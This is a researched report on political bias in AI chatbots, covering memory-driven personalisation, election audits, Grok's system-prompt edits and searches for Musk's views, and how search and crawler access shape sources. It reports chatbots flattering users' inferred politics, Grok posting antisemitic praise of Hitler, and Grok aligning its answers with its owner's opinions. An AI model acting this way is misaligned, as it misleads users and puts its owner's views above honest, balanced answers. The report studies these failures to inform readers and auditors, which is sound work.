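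Results for race and gender are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on how the researcher signals the user's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They signalled the user's race and gender through an earlier conversation or a memory note that gave either a first name or the group itself. They also signalled race through dialect. They wrote the questions so that the right answer was the same for everyone.

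Each type of signal changed the answers for Black and White users in nearly the same way, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the changes. Changes for the same racial group under different types of signal had a correlation of only 0.66. Some signals made GPT-5.2's legal advice more favourable to Black users, and others made it less favourable. Neumann and colleagues used only one sentence per identity in each position, so their figures may partly reflect those particular sentences rather than how the models treat the groups in general.

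### What chatbots store about their users

Stored details about the user often end up in the system prompt without a deployer writing them there. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites extracted prompts which suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add notes about the user at the start of each conversation. These notes can be as sensitive as the identities in Neumann and colleagues' experiment. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people, in which 28% contained personal data that the EU's privacy law classes as sensitive. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that early memory saved details mostly when users asked.

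For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, and collected an average of 90 questions from each. They then gave several models either these conversations or memory profiles based on them, and asked for advice on personal disputes. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not indicate that the user had done anything wrong. Memory profiles raised sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory does not inevitably make a model more sycophantic.

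Participants rated how well each political explanation reflected their own views. Explanations written with their history matched their views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly. GPT-4.1 mini inferred the views of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 those of 45%. In those cases, ratings rose by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. People who rarely mention politics may therefore see little of this effect. However, the sample was small, and the ratings measured users' perceptions of the answers, not whether the facts in them had changed.

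### ChatGPT in the days before the 2026 midterms

Researchers at Princeton University tested ChatGPT's memory feature in the accounts of 160 users between October 31 and November 3, 2026. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. According to the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a browser extension sent each question through the participant's own account twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record (for example, how tariffs had affected the country), voting advice and local election news. The researchers asked participants about their politics separately and never passed those responses to ChatGPT.

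Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory had been on. ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing changes, so the researchers measured how much two memory-off answers differed and subtracted that from the difference between memory-on and memory-off answers. Memory added 0.12 standard deviations of difference, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

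Unlike the first figure, the second has a direction. Memory moved answers towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. That average could come from a barely noticeable shift in every answer, or from a full-point shift in one answer out of twelve and none in the rest. The full-point shift would matter much more to the person who got that answer.

The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers attribute the slant to what the answers emphasised, since they found no substantial differences in tone or sources. This would be informational bias of a kind that fact-checkers don't catch. The results are preliminary, and one detail has already changed. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), an article about the audit on the journalism site Nieman Lab,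 quotes an earlier version in which answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

The effect is much smaller than in the biography experiments. If memory moved answers to Democrats and Republicans equally far, it would widen the gap between them by about 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, compared with at least 0.61 on a five-point scale in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study. That study stated the user's ideology right before the question and made the model pick an option. A real memory may contain only non-political details, such as a recipe or a job title, and ChatGPT could cover several views in its full answers. The Princeton figure is the better guide to what users saw that week. It may slightly understate the effect of all personalisation, because a chatbot with its memory off can often still see the user's name, approximate location and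 usage data. The participants had also agreed to install a research tool, so they may not be typical.

A separate MIT project is collecting chatbots' answers to election questions. Its researchers told the *New York Times* that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

### Relevant details and welcome answers

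Knowing about a user often helps a chatbot give better answers. Suppose a new minimum wage applies to small firms a year later than to large ones. The café owner needs to know that, and a model that remembers her café can put it first. But the research on wages and jobs is the same whether she or her waiter asks. If the model presents the evidence of job losses as stronger to her than to him, it is telling her what she is likely to want to hear rather than selecting what is relevant to her.

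Pulipaka and colleagues built a test around this distinction. It has 200 cases in which a stored belief or trait should not change a factual answer, and 200 in which details from one part of a user's life are irrelevant to a question about another. A further 100 cases check that the model uses a memory when it should, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring all its memories of the user. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97% in the first set and 53% in the second.

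Everyday failure rates are probably much lower, because the researchers used a search program that repeatedly altered the memories and questions to find combinations on which models failed, then kept the most effective ones. The 97% shows only that such failures are easy to find in nearly every model. The comparison between the sets is more informative. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates in the first two, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful memories. Models' ability to resist unwanted influence was only weakly related to their ability to use helpful memories, so developers may be able to reduce that influence without giving up much useful personalisation.

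Emphasis is harder to judge. One of the Princeton questions came from a voter who cared most about the cost of living, so an answer that began with the candidates' plans on prices would follow the voter's request. Putting one party's best arguments first because a stored note suggested that the voter belonged to that party would be different. A ChatGPT user may not know that the software saved a remark about a union meeting months ago, or that the remark affected today's answer about tariffs. This weakens the defense that people also choose newspapers that share their outlook, since newspaper readers know which paper they picked.

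Tailoring is hardest to justify when it changes how sure the model sounds about facts. *AI Pandering* had language models play users with different, unstated politics in long conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. Both chatbots adjusted their agreement, their confidence in factual claims and the news sources they recommended to match the politics they inferred. They moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, though these figures don't measure how far the chatbots moved. One topic was vaccine safety, where the right answer can depend on a user's age or medical history but not on party loyalty.

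## Changes to Grok's system prompt and their effects

Most deployers edit their system prompts without announcing it, so outsiders rarely know which version produced an answer. Grok is the best documented exception. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now called SpaceXAI, makes Grok. People can use it in an app, on its website, or by tagging it in a post on Musk's social network X, where it replies in public, so many users can notice a change in its answers within hours. In May 2025 xAI also began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated history of edits.

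### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025, X users found that an instruction was keeping Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed the instruction on a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company withdrew it.

The next known edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, when someone changed the prompt of the bot on X. xAI later called the change unauthorised and said that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". For several hours, Grok brought up a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions on all sorts of subjects. In a reply quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok responded to a question about a baseball player's salary by discussing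 murders of white farmers and an anti-apartheid song. Gold points out in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that a South African court and other experts have rejected the genocide claim.

The prompt almost certainly caused these replies. They started suddenly, appeared under unrelated questions and stopped within hours, and xAI then confirmed that it had restored the earlier prompt. Retraining a model is slower and harder to undo than editing its prompt. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot's output very quickly, without regard for side effects, would edit the system prompt.

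xAI did not name the person who made the edit, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* complained that the company's explanation left more questions than it answered. Platformer noted that Musk often posts similar claims about South Africa, though that doesn't show that he ordered the change. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the edit had bypassed its review process. The company promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and public prompts.

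TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the first prompts xAI published described Grok as "extremely skeptical". The prompts also warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authorities or media. Grok's instructions therefore included distrust of the press before the better-known changes in July.

### July 2025

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. xAI then changed Grok's system prompt several times in ten days. The table draws on The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025), and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

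| Date | Instruction in brief | Observed effect | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 6 | Assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased"; don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated | Replies attacking Democrats and citing conservative sources | xAI removed the second instruction from Grok 3 after July 8 |
| July 7, 11 p.m. Pacific | Old lines return by mistake, including "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | Antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler | xAI disabled the bot on X after 16 hours and removed the lines |
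| July 11 | Do "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" | Grok answered that there are only two genders; on July 8 it had answered "potentially infinite" | On July 15 xAI went back to a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers |

The evidence for the first row consists of replies that users chose to share. In one, Grok wrote that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. These replies show what Grok could produce under the new prompt, but not how its average answer changed.

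xAI gave a fuller account of the failure on July 8, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler". An update to code that feeds the bot on X had reinserted instructions that the company no longer used. Its engineers then ran ablations, tests in which they removed parts of the instructions to see what each contributed. They blamed three lines. One was the line about offending people who are politically correct. Another told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging.

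The bot on X receives other people's posts as part of its context, so an instruction to match their tone makes an extremist post an example to imitate, even though the instructions about tone and engagement don't mention politics. According to xAI, the three lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread and to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging.

xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. That seems too generous to the model. A model with firmer training against hate speech might have answered the same instructions with rude jokes. Musk himself said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes the model at least as much as the prompt.

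The Decoder considered xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and traced the failure to Musk's efforts to build his politics into Grok. But the timing supports part of xAI's account. The published "politically incorrect" instruction had been in use for about a day before the old lines returned, and Grok 4 launched with the same instruction on July 9 without a similar wave of Hitler praise, so that instruction probably wasn't enough to cause the failure by itself. xAI published only the conclusions of its ablations, so outsiders can't check how much each line contributed.

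Willison (2025) found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people doesn't appear anywhere in the history of Grok's published prompts, so people reading those prompts couldn't have spotted the problem. After its apology, xAI kept the permission to be politically incorrect but required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It also told Grok to assume that both X users and the media are biased.

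### Old prompts, same questions

The *New York Times* tested the prompts systematically and published the results in September 2025. Its reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, which lets outside software use the model directly and supply a system prompt. They attached prompts that xAI had used on different dates to approximate earlier versions of the public bot.

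One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of May 16, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the prompt of July 6, it answered that data and analysis linked the left to more incidents of violence. Musk had complained in June after Grok told a user, on the same subject, that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Deaths and incidents are different measures, so a model can favour one side by reporting only one of them.

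By July 11, answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. FlowingData, a site about statistics, quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Random variation probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the reporters must have asked each question many times. WBUR (2025) reports that the study covered thousands of answers, and asking 41 questions once with each of five prompts would produce only 205.

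The split differs from what Bućan and colleagues found with their personas, where right-wing economic views tended to come with traditional social views, possibly because xAI's instructions didn't name an ideology. A model told to distrust official sources and ignore political correctness could become more libertarian, favouring less government in both the economy and private decisions such as abortion. The *Times* attributed the leftward answers to Musk's limited ability to alter Grok's behaviour. Both explanations may be right, since a vague instruction leaves much of the answer to the model's training.

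The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that lacked the public bot's instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If both versions used the same model, the prompt caused the difference. The Decoder concludes that the public bot's slant was a deliberate editorial choice. That reading is reasonable, since Musk had publicly promised to fix answers he disliked.

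The business version may still have had a prompt. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that by November 2025, xAI's repository included text that the company inserts before requests sent to Grok models through the API. If xAI was already doing this during the test, the business version would not show how the model behaves without instructions. The inserted text would not explain, however, why old prompts produced different answers.

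What counts as "neutral" also depends on the baseline. In most of the studies described earlier, rival models answered from left of centre. *Don't Change My View* (2025) used the deployed Grok 4 prompt, including its "politically incorrect" line, as the neutral condition of an experiment.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on July 9, according to PolitiFact, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked it "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and demanded a one-word answer. The model's reasoning trace, the notes it writes before answering, showed that it searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

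Other people got similar results. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the same conflict, 54 of the answer's 64 citations concerned Musk's views. The news agency AFP asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York. According to AFP's report on SpaceDaily, Grok checked polls, found that Musk's latest posts did not mention the election, and wrote that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, however, Grok did not refer to Musk.

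The published prompt contained no instruction to run these searches. It instructed Grok to find sources representing all parties for controversial questions, so a search limited to Musk's posts went against it. Willison also had Grok print the instructions for its search tool, which didn't mention Musk. A model can misreport its own instructions, but xAI's later explanation matched what he found.

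On July 15 the company said that when a user asks "What do you think?", the model reasons that an AI has no opinion but, because it identifies itself as xAI's Grok 4, searches for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". Willison had guessed much the same four days earlier. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested to the Associated Press that Grok read "Who do you support?" as a question about xAI's leadership. In the same report, published by The Journal as *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, the software architect Tim Kellogg said that earlier oddities had come from system prompts, but this one seemed "baked into the core of Grok".

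A test with different wording supports this explanation. When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides. This was a single trial, and Grok's answers varied. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

The prompt, the training and the search tool each contributed to the bias. The prompt identified the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI". In training, the model had learned that Musk owns xAI, and had apparently also learned to treat a request for its opinion as a question about the company. The search tool put Musk's posts into the context, where they could influence the answer like any other retrieved passage. A chatbot whose owner rarely posted about politics might also search for its owner's views without anyone noticing, because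 its searches would find little.

Web search could also bring Grok's earlier output into its new answers. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the week-old "MechaHitler" meme.

xAI responded by editing the prompt again. By July 13, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), a note in the prompt described following the developers' public statements as not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model. On July 15 xAI added a line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Willison (2025) found a further instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity or preferences.

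Grok continued to favour Musk. In November 2025 its replies described him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. xAI deleted many of these posts, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, while Musk said that users had manipulated the bot into absurd praise. Manipulation may explain the extreme wording, but not why the praise went so consistently to him. In one set of tests that AllMind summarises, Grok chose Musk over Peyton Manning as a quarterback and over Monet as a painter, but ranked a few athletes above him. A promise to fix the model was still in the public prompt four months after it first appeared there.

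### When several parts change at once

Between May 16 and July 11, xAI changed the public Grok bot's prompt and replaced its model, and the posts available to its search tool changed every day. A user who saw Grok's answers move to the right over that period could not tell which change was responsible. The *Times* comparison is more informative because its reporters deliberately varied the prompt. But it leaves out what happened on July 8, which the posts in each thread helped cause.

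Researchers disagree about what caused one well-known change in Grok's answers. In July a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix by morning. The next day Grok named low fertility, a favourite concern of his. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* cites this episode but attributes Grok's political shift mainly to fine-tuning. The overnight change fits a prompt edit better than fine-tuning, since xAI can edit a prompt in minutes. The second answer could also have come from the new model or from a search that found Musk's complaint.

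Brookings also ran its own tests and found that Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass Test since a 2024 study. But its answers to a Pew Research Center quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". The comparison with 2024 reflects every change xAI made to the model and the prompt in between, so it can't support the emphasis on fine-tuning.

Separate evidence suggests that xAI's training had political aims. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Business Insider saw internal documents advising data labellers to mark examples of "woke ideology". Such documents don't show how much the training changed the model's answers.

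### Grok after the published record stops

xAI's public record of its prompts ends in November 2025. In September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI still listed November 18, 2025 as the last update to the prompt repository, although the company had released several new models. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products. xAI has probably gone on editing Grok's instructions, but outsiders can no longer match a change in its answers to a dated edit.

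*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question and to the first follow-up that pressed it for one. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives, and the content of the answers had also changed considerably. The audit could not determine whether xAI intended these changes or they were a side effect of other training decisions.

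In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and insisted that they name one candidate. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI objected that the API test does not represent what people see in ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, replied that the apps did answer after simple changes to the request, and that their choices largely matched the earlier results.

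As with the questionnaires, a forced choice can exaggerate a small preference. Even so, Grok and GPT disagreed in more than 90% of races, whereas in 2025 the *Times* found that Grok's business version resembled ChatGPT. Grok 4.1 Fast was also the only model on the economic right in Sakhawat and colleagues' test, which used no persona. The studies used different questions, so they don't measure a trend, but they suggest that newer Grok models lean right even without the public bot's prompt. Text that xAI inserts into API requests could still account for some of this slant.

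Whatever changes xAI has made, Grok does not always side with its owner, Elon Musk. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Grok publicly criticised Musk for friendly exchanges with a Nazi on X.

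## How search queries and site access decide what the model reads

Grok's searches for Musk's posts drew attention because users could see them. Every chatbot with web search goes through similar steps. It decides whether to search, writes a query, and opens some of the results. Website owners can also limit what it reads by blocking a company's crawler, the program that fetches pages. Any of these choices can bias an answer, even if the model accurately summarises every page it opens.

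### Whether to search, and what to search for

A chatbot with search switched on may still answer from its weights alone. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. According to the models' logs, Google's Gemini visited no website for 34% of its answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o for 24%, and Sonar, from the AI search company Perplexity, for 2%. The logs may leave out some visits, so these rates could be too high. Skipping the search does little harm when the question is about grammar, but an answer about an election may be wrong about who is running.

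When a model does search, the query limits what it can find. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 US Senate races, leaving each model to work out what a voter needed to know. They repeated the question daily for the 18 days before the November 2026 election and collected more than 15,750 answers, about five per model, race and day.

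Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and the candidates' policies for 6%. GPT and Gemini mostly searched for policies and hardly ever for polls. Grok searched for nearly everything, including how to vote.

GPT and Claude also cited different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also relied on Wikipedia and polls. Voters therefore probably learned more about who was ahead from Claude and more about what the candidates promised from GPT. Both answers could be accurate, so this is a form of informational bias, though it doesn't obviously favour either party.

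A model that relies on campaign sites can repeat candidates' claims without checking them. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes asking GPT-5.4 about a congressional primary in Florida. When a candidate claimed to care about affordability, the model passed this on without comparing it with the candidate's voting record.

Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. Each model also favoured a different news outlet: the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events, more often than any site that averages polls. Models that use different sources can still give the same answer, since outlets such as AP and PBS often report the same facts. Chance may also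 explain some of the low overlap, because a model can return different pages when it gets the same question twice. Measuring the overlap between two answers from the same model would help show how much.

AI search engines also cite different websites from those that ordinary search engines return. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. Only 38% of the websites appeared in both kinds of results, and 37% appeared only in the AI engines' citations. Even Google's ordinary search, AI Mode and Gemini cited substantially different sites from one another. The researchers think this is probably because AI engines break the user's question into smaller queries. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they didn't collect those queries.

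### Which sites let the crawler in

A website's owner can ask specific crawlers to stay away by listing them in a public file called robots.txt. Crawlers don't have to obey the file, but two studies cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did.

Companies often run separate crawlers for separate purposes. OpenAI's GPTBot collects text for training, OAI-SearchBot supports its search engine, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages when a user requests them. A newspaper can therefore block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. Google, by contrast, has a single setting, Google-Extended, that controls both whether Google may train Gemini on a site and whether Gemini may use the site as a source for its answers, according to a list of crawlers in *Strategic Response of News Publishers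 to Generative AI* (2025).

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, was blocked by 58.0% of politically neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. It was also blocked by 55.4% of outlets with high ratings for factual reporting, compared with 3.7% of those with low ratings. A company that collected all the text these files allowed would therefore get too much partisan and unreliable news.

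These figures concern training, however, and are a weaker guide to what a chatbot can open today. In every group, fewer outlets blocked ChatGPT-User than GPTBot. Among the million most visited websites, 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User and 10.6% blocked GPTBot.

Licensing deals give AI companies unequal access to websites. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, so ChatGPT might be able to read an article that a rival can't, even if both find it with the same query. A rival may still get the news indirectly, because sites such as Yahoo republish other outlets' reporting.

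### Voting advice in Japan's 2026 election

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tried to link site access to a specific skew in answers. In the week before Japan's general election of February 8, 2026, they asked models which of eleven parties a synthetic voter should support in the proportional part of the election, where people vote for a party rather than a candidate.

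The researchers combined two genders, eleven regions, urban or rural residence and 25 policy conditions into 1,100 voter profiles. In the control condition, the voter expressed no opinion. In the other 24, the voter took a left-leaning or right-leaning position on one of 12 issues and called that issue the most important. The researchers submitted the full set of profiles to four models on seven days and to a fifth on five days, making 36,300 submissions in all. The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched only the web and one that also searched X. The researchers instructed the models to search for current information and name a single party.

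Miyazaki and Hall report that voters' policy positions shifted recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points from the control condition, while demographic details shifted them by 0.5 to 7.0 points. For example, the web-only Grok recommended the Japanese Communist Party to 1.6% of voters without a stated opinion and to about 99% of those who wanted to keep the pacifist constitution unchanged, an increase of 97.4 points.

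The table shows how seven left-leaning positions changed the probability of a Communist Party recommendation, in percentage points.

| Voter's position | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok (web) | Grok (web and X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 33.8 | 84.7 | 88.3 | 97.7 | 99.7 |
| Keep the constitution unchanged | 54.4 | 65.8 | 37.3 | 97.4 | 98.4 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | 56.8 | 67.1 | 85.0 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
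| Move away from nuclear power | 74.6 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 90.5 | 66.9 |
| Allow separate surnames in marriage | 9.2 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Remove the sales tax on food | 5.1 | −7.3 | 5.8 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Accept more foreign workers | 0.9 | −6.9 | 5.5 | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Only the stronger effects fall in the range of 50 to 98 points. Left-leaning positions on food tax and foreign workers barely increased recommendations for the Communists. GPT-5 Mini became 72 points more likely to recommend the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) to a voter who wanted more foreign workers. The wording may explain this, because the voter argued that labour shortages were driving companies into bankruptcy.

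The models did not favour the left when voters stated no opinion. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the LDP to between 41% and 50% of these voters, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini declined to name a party more than half the time. No model recommended the Communists to more than 7.3% of them. Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored on the economic right in the questionnaire study described earlier, showed some of the largest shifts towards the Communists when voters took a left-leaning position.

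Left-leaning voters had other parties to choose from. A newspaper questionnaire and the parties' manifestos showed that whenever the Communists took a left-leaning position on an issue, at least one other party took the same one, most often the Social Democrats and often Reiwa Shinsengumi. The Communists hold only about 0.9% of lower house seats, according to Free Systems, so their size doesn't explain the models' choice either.

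The models had to name a single party, so the figures near 100 points may reflect only a slight preference for the Communists over the Social Democrats. The question about China is better evidence of a skew, because the recommendation there did not follow from the parties' stated positions. The Social Democrats supported closer relations and the Communists took no side, yet GPT-5 Mini became 60 points more likely to recommend the Communists to a voter who wanted cooperation with China.

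GPT-5 Mini also declined to recommend a party more often to voters with right-leaning positions (21.1%) than to those with left-leaning ones (16.4%). The rate was 37.9% for voters who opposed taking in more foreign workers.

### The open party website as a possible cause

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the convergence to the sources that the models could reach. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, free online. In 2025, Japan's newspaper association asked AI companies to respect robots.txt restrictions, which it said major papers had already put in place. Two of those papers, *Asahi Shimbun* and *Nikkei*, have also sued Perplexity. In this account, a chatbot searching for Japanese political news reads the party's newspaper because it can't access independent coverage.

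The citation counts partly support this. GPT-5 Mini linked to the Communist Party's website 3,637 times, second only to the site of the broadcaster TV Asahi, with 4,828 links. Party websites were the most common type of source in 42.2% of its answers, and national newspapers in only 12.9%. The Communist Party's site also ranked second for the version of Grok that searched only the web (2,929 links) and third for the version that searched X (2,734). A chart in the same paper gives somewhat higher counts but the same order.

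However, newspapers were the main type of source for both versions of Grok, and the web-only version cited *Nikkei* more than any other site. Grok still recommended the Communists to left-leaning voters more consistently than GPT-5 Mini did on most issues, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a lack of newspapers caused the convergence.

The counts also don't establish whether a model chose the Communists before or after reading their website. A model that had already chosen them would naturally link to the site to explain why. Comparing how often each model cited the site when the voter had no opinion would help separate the two possibilities.

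The researchers then tested whether models can tell party material from journalism. They gave four models a list of 30 web addresses and asked each model to label every address as news media or public relations. The list contained 13 newspapers and broadcasters, 11 party news pages and six other sites, such as those of a university and a pop group. Each model labeled the list 100 times with search on and 100 times with search off, and the order of the addresses changed each time.

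The models almost always recognised the newspapers and broadcasters. Their labels for party pages varied widely, and in some conditions a model called a party page news nearly every time. Hall writes that the models often made this mistake with the Communist Party's site. But the party's *Akahata* looks like a newspaper, with news articles and signed editorials, and the study acknowledges that calling it news media is not straightforwardly wrong. English-language partisan sites that pose as local news outlets are similarly hard to classify.

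It is unclear how much these labels affected the recommendations. The models disagreed about which party pages were news, but all of them directed left-leaning voters to the Communists. Labelling a web address alone is also a different task from judging an article while writing an answer.

In the most direct test of search's role, Miyazaki and Hall reran the 1,100 profiles on four models on March 11, after the election, with and without search. Without search, left-leaning positions still raised Communist recommendations in all four models. Turning search off left the effect as large or slightly larger for GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but substantially weakened it for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

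They repeated the test six days later with four of the strongest models available. Each model was tested on 100 profiles with search and 100 without. The table shows the average effect of a left-leaning position on Communist recommendations, in percentage points.

| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 96 of the 100 questions without search, leaving too few answers to compare. The table covers too few profiles for its small differences to mean much. But nearly all of the effect remained when the models could not read the party's website or anything else on the web.

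Live search was therefore not the main cause for most of the models tested. The paper's appendix acknowledges this, calling the pattern "a structural feature of these models", but its abstract attributes the convergence to the information environment. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Hall's university, overstates the role of sources when it says the results "are driven by which sources models can access".

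A weaker version of the explanation may still be right. GPT-5 Mini cited party websites more than newspapers and lost much of the effect without search, as one would expect if those pages influenced it. But switching off search removed every page at once, so the test can't isolate the influence of the Communist site. An open website could also have influenced the other models earlier, by supplying more of their training text. In that case the bias would be in the weights, and blocking or adding a site today would not remove it. Or the models may associate these positions with the Communists simply because the party is old and well known. Miyazaki and Hall did not test either idea.

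### Adding posts from X

The two versions of Grok use the same model, but only one includes X as a source. In that version, x.com was the most cited site, with 6,194 links, and 41.2% of answers drew mainly on national newspapers, compared with 48.0% in the version without X.

The recommendations changed much less. The LDP lost 1.4 percentage points and the Communists lost 1.0. The left-wing Reiwa Shinsengumi gained the most, at 1.9 points, and the Social Democrats gained 0.6. Miyazaki and Hall describe this as a modest move to the left and contrast it with the common view in the United States that content on X leans right. They suggest that politicians from all sides use X in Japan, where it is the most popular social network.

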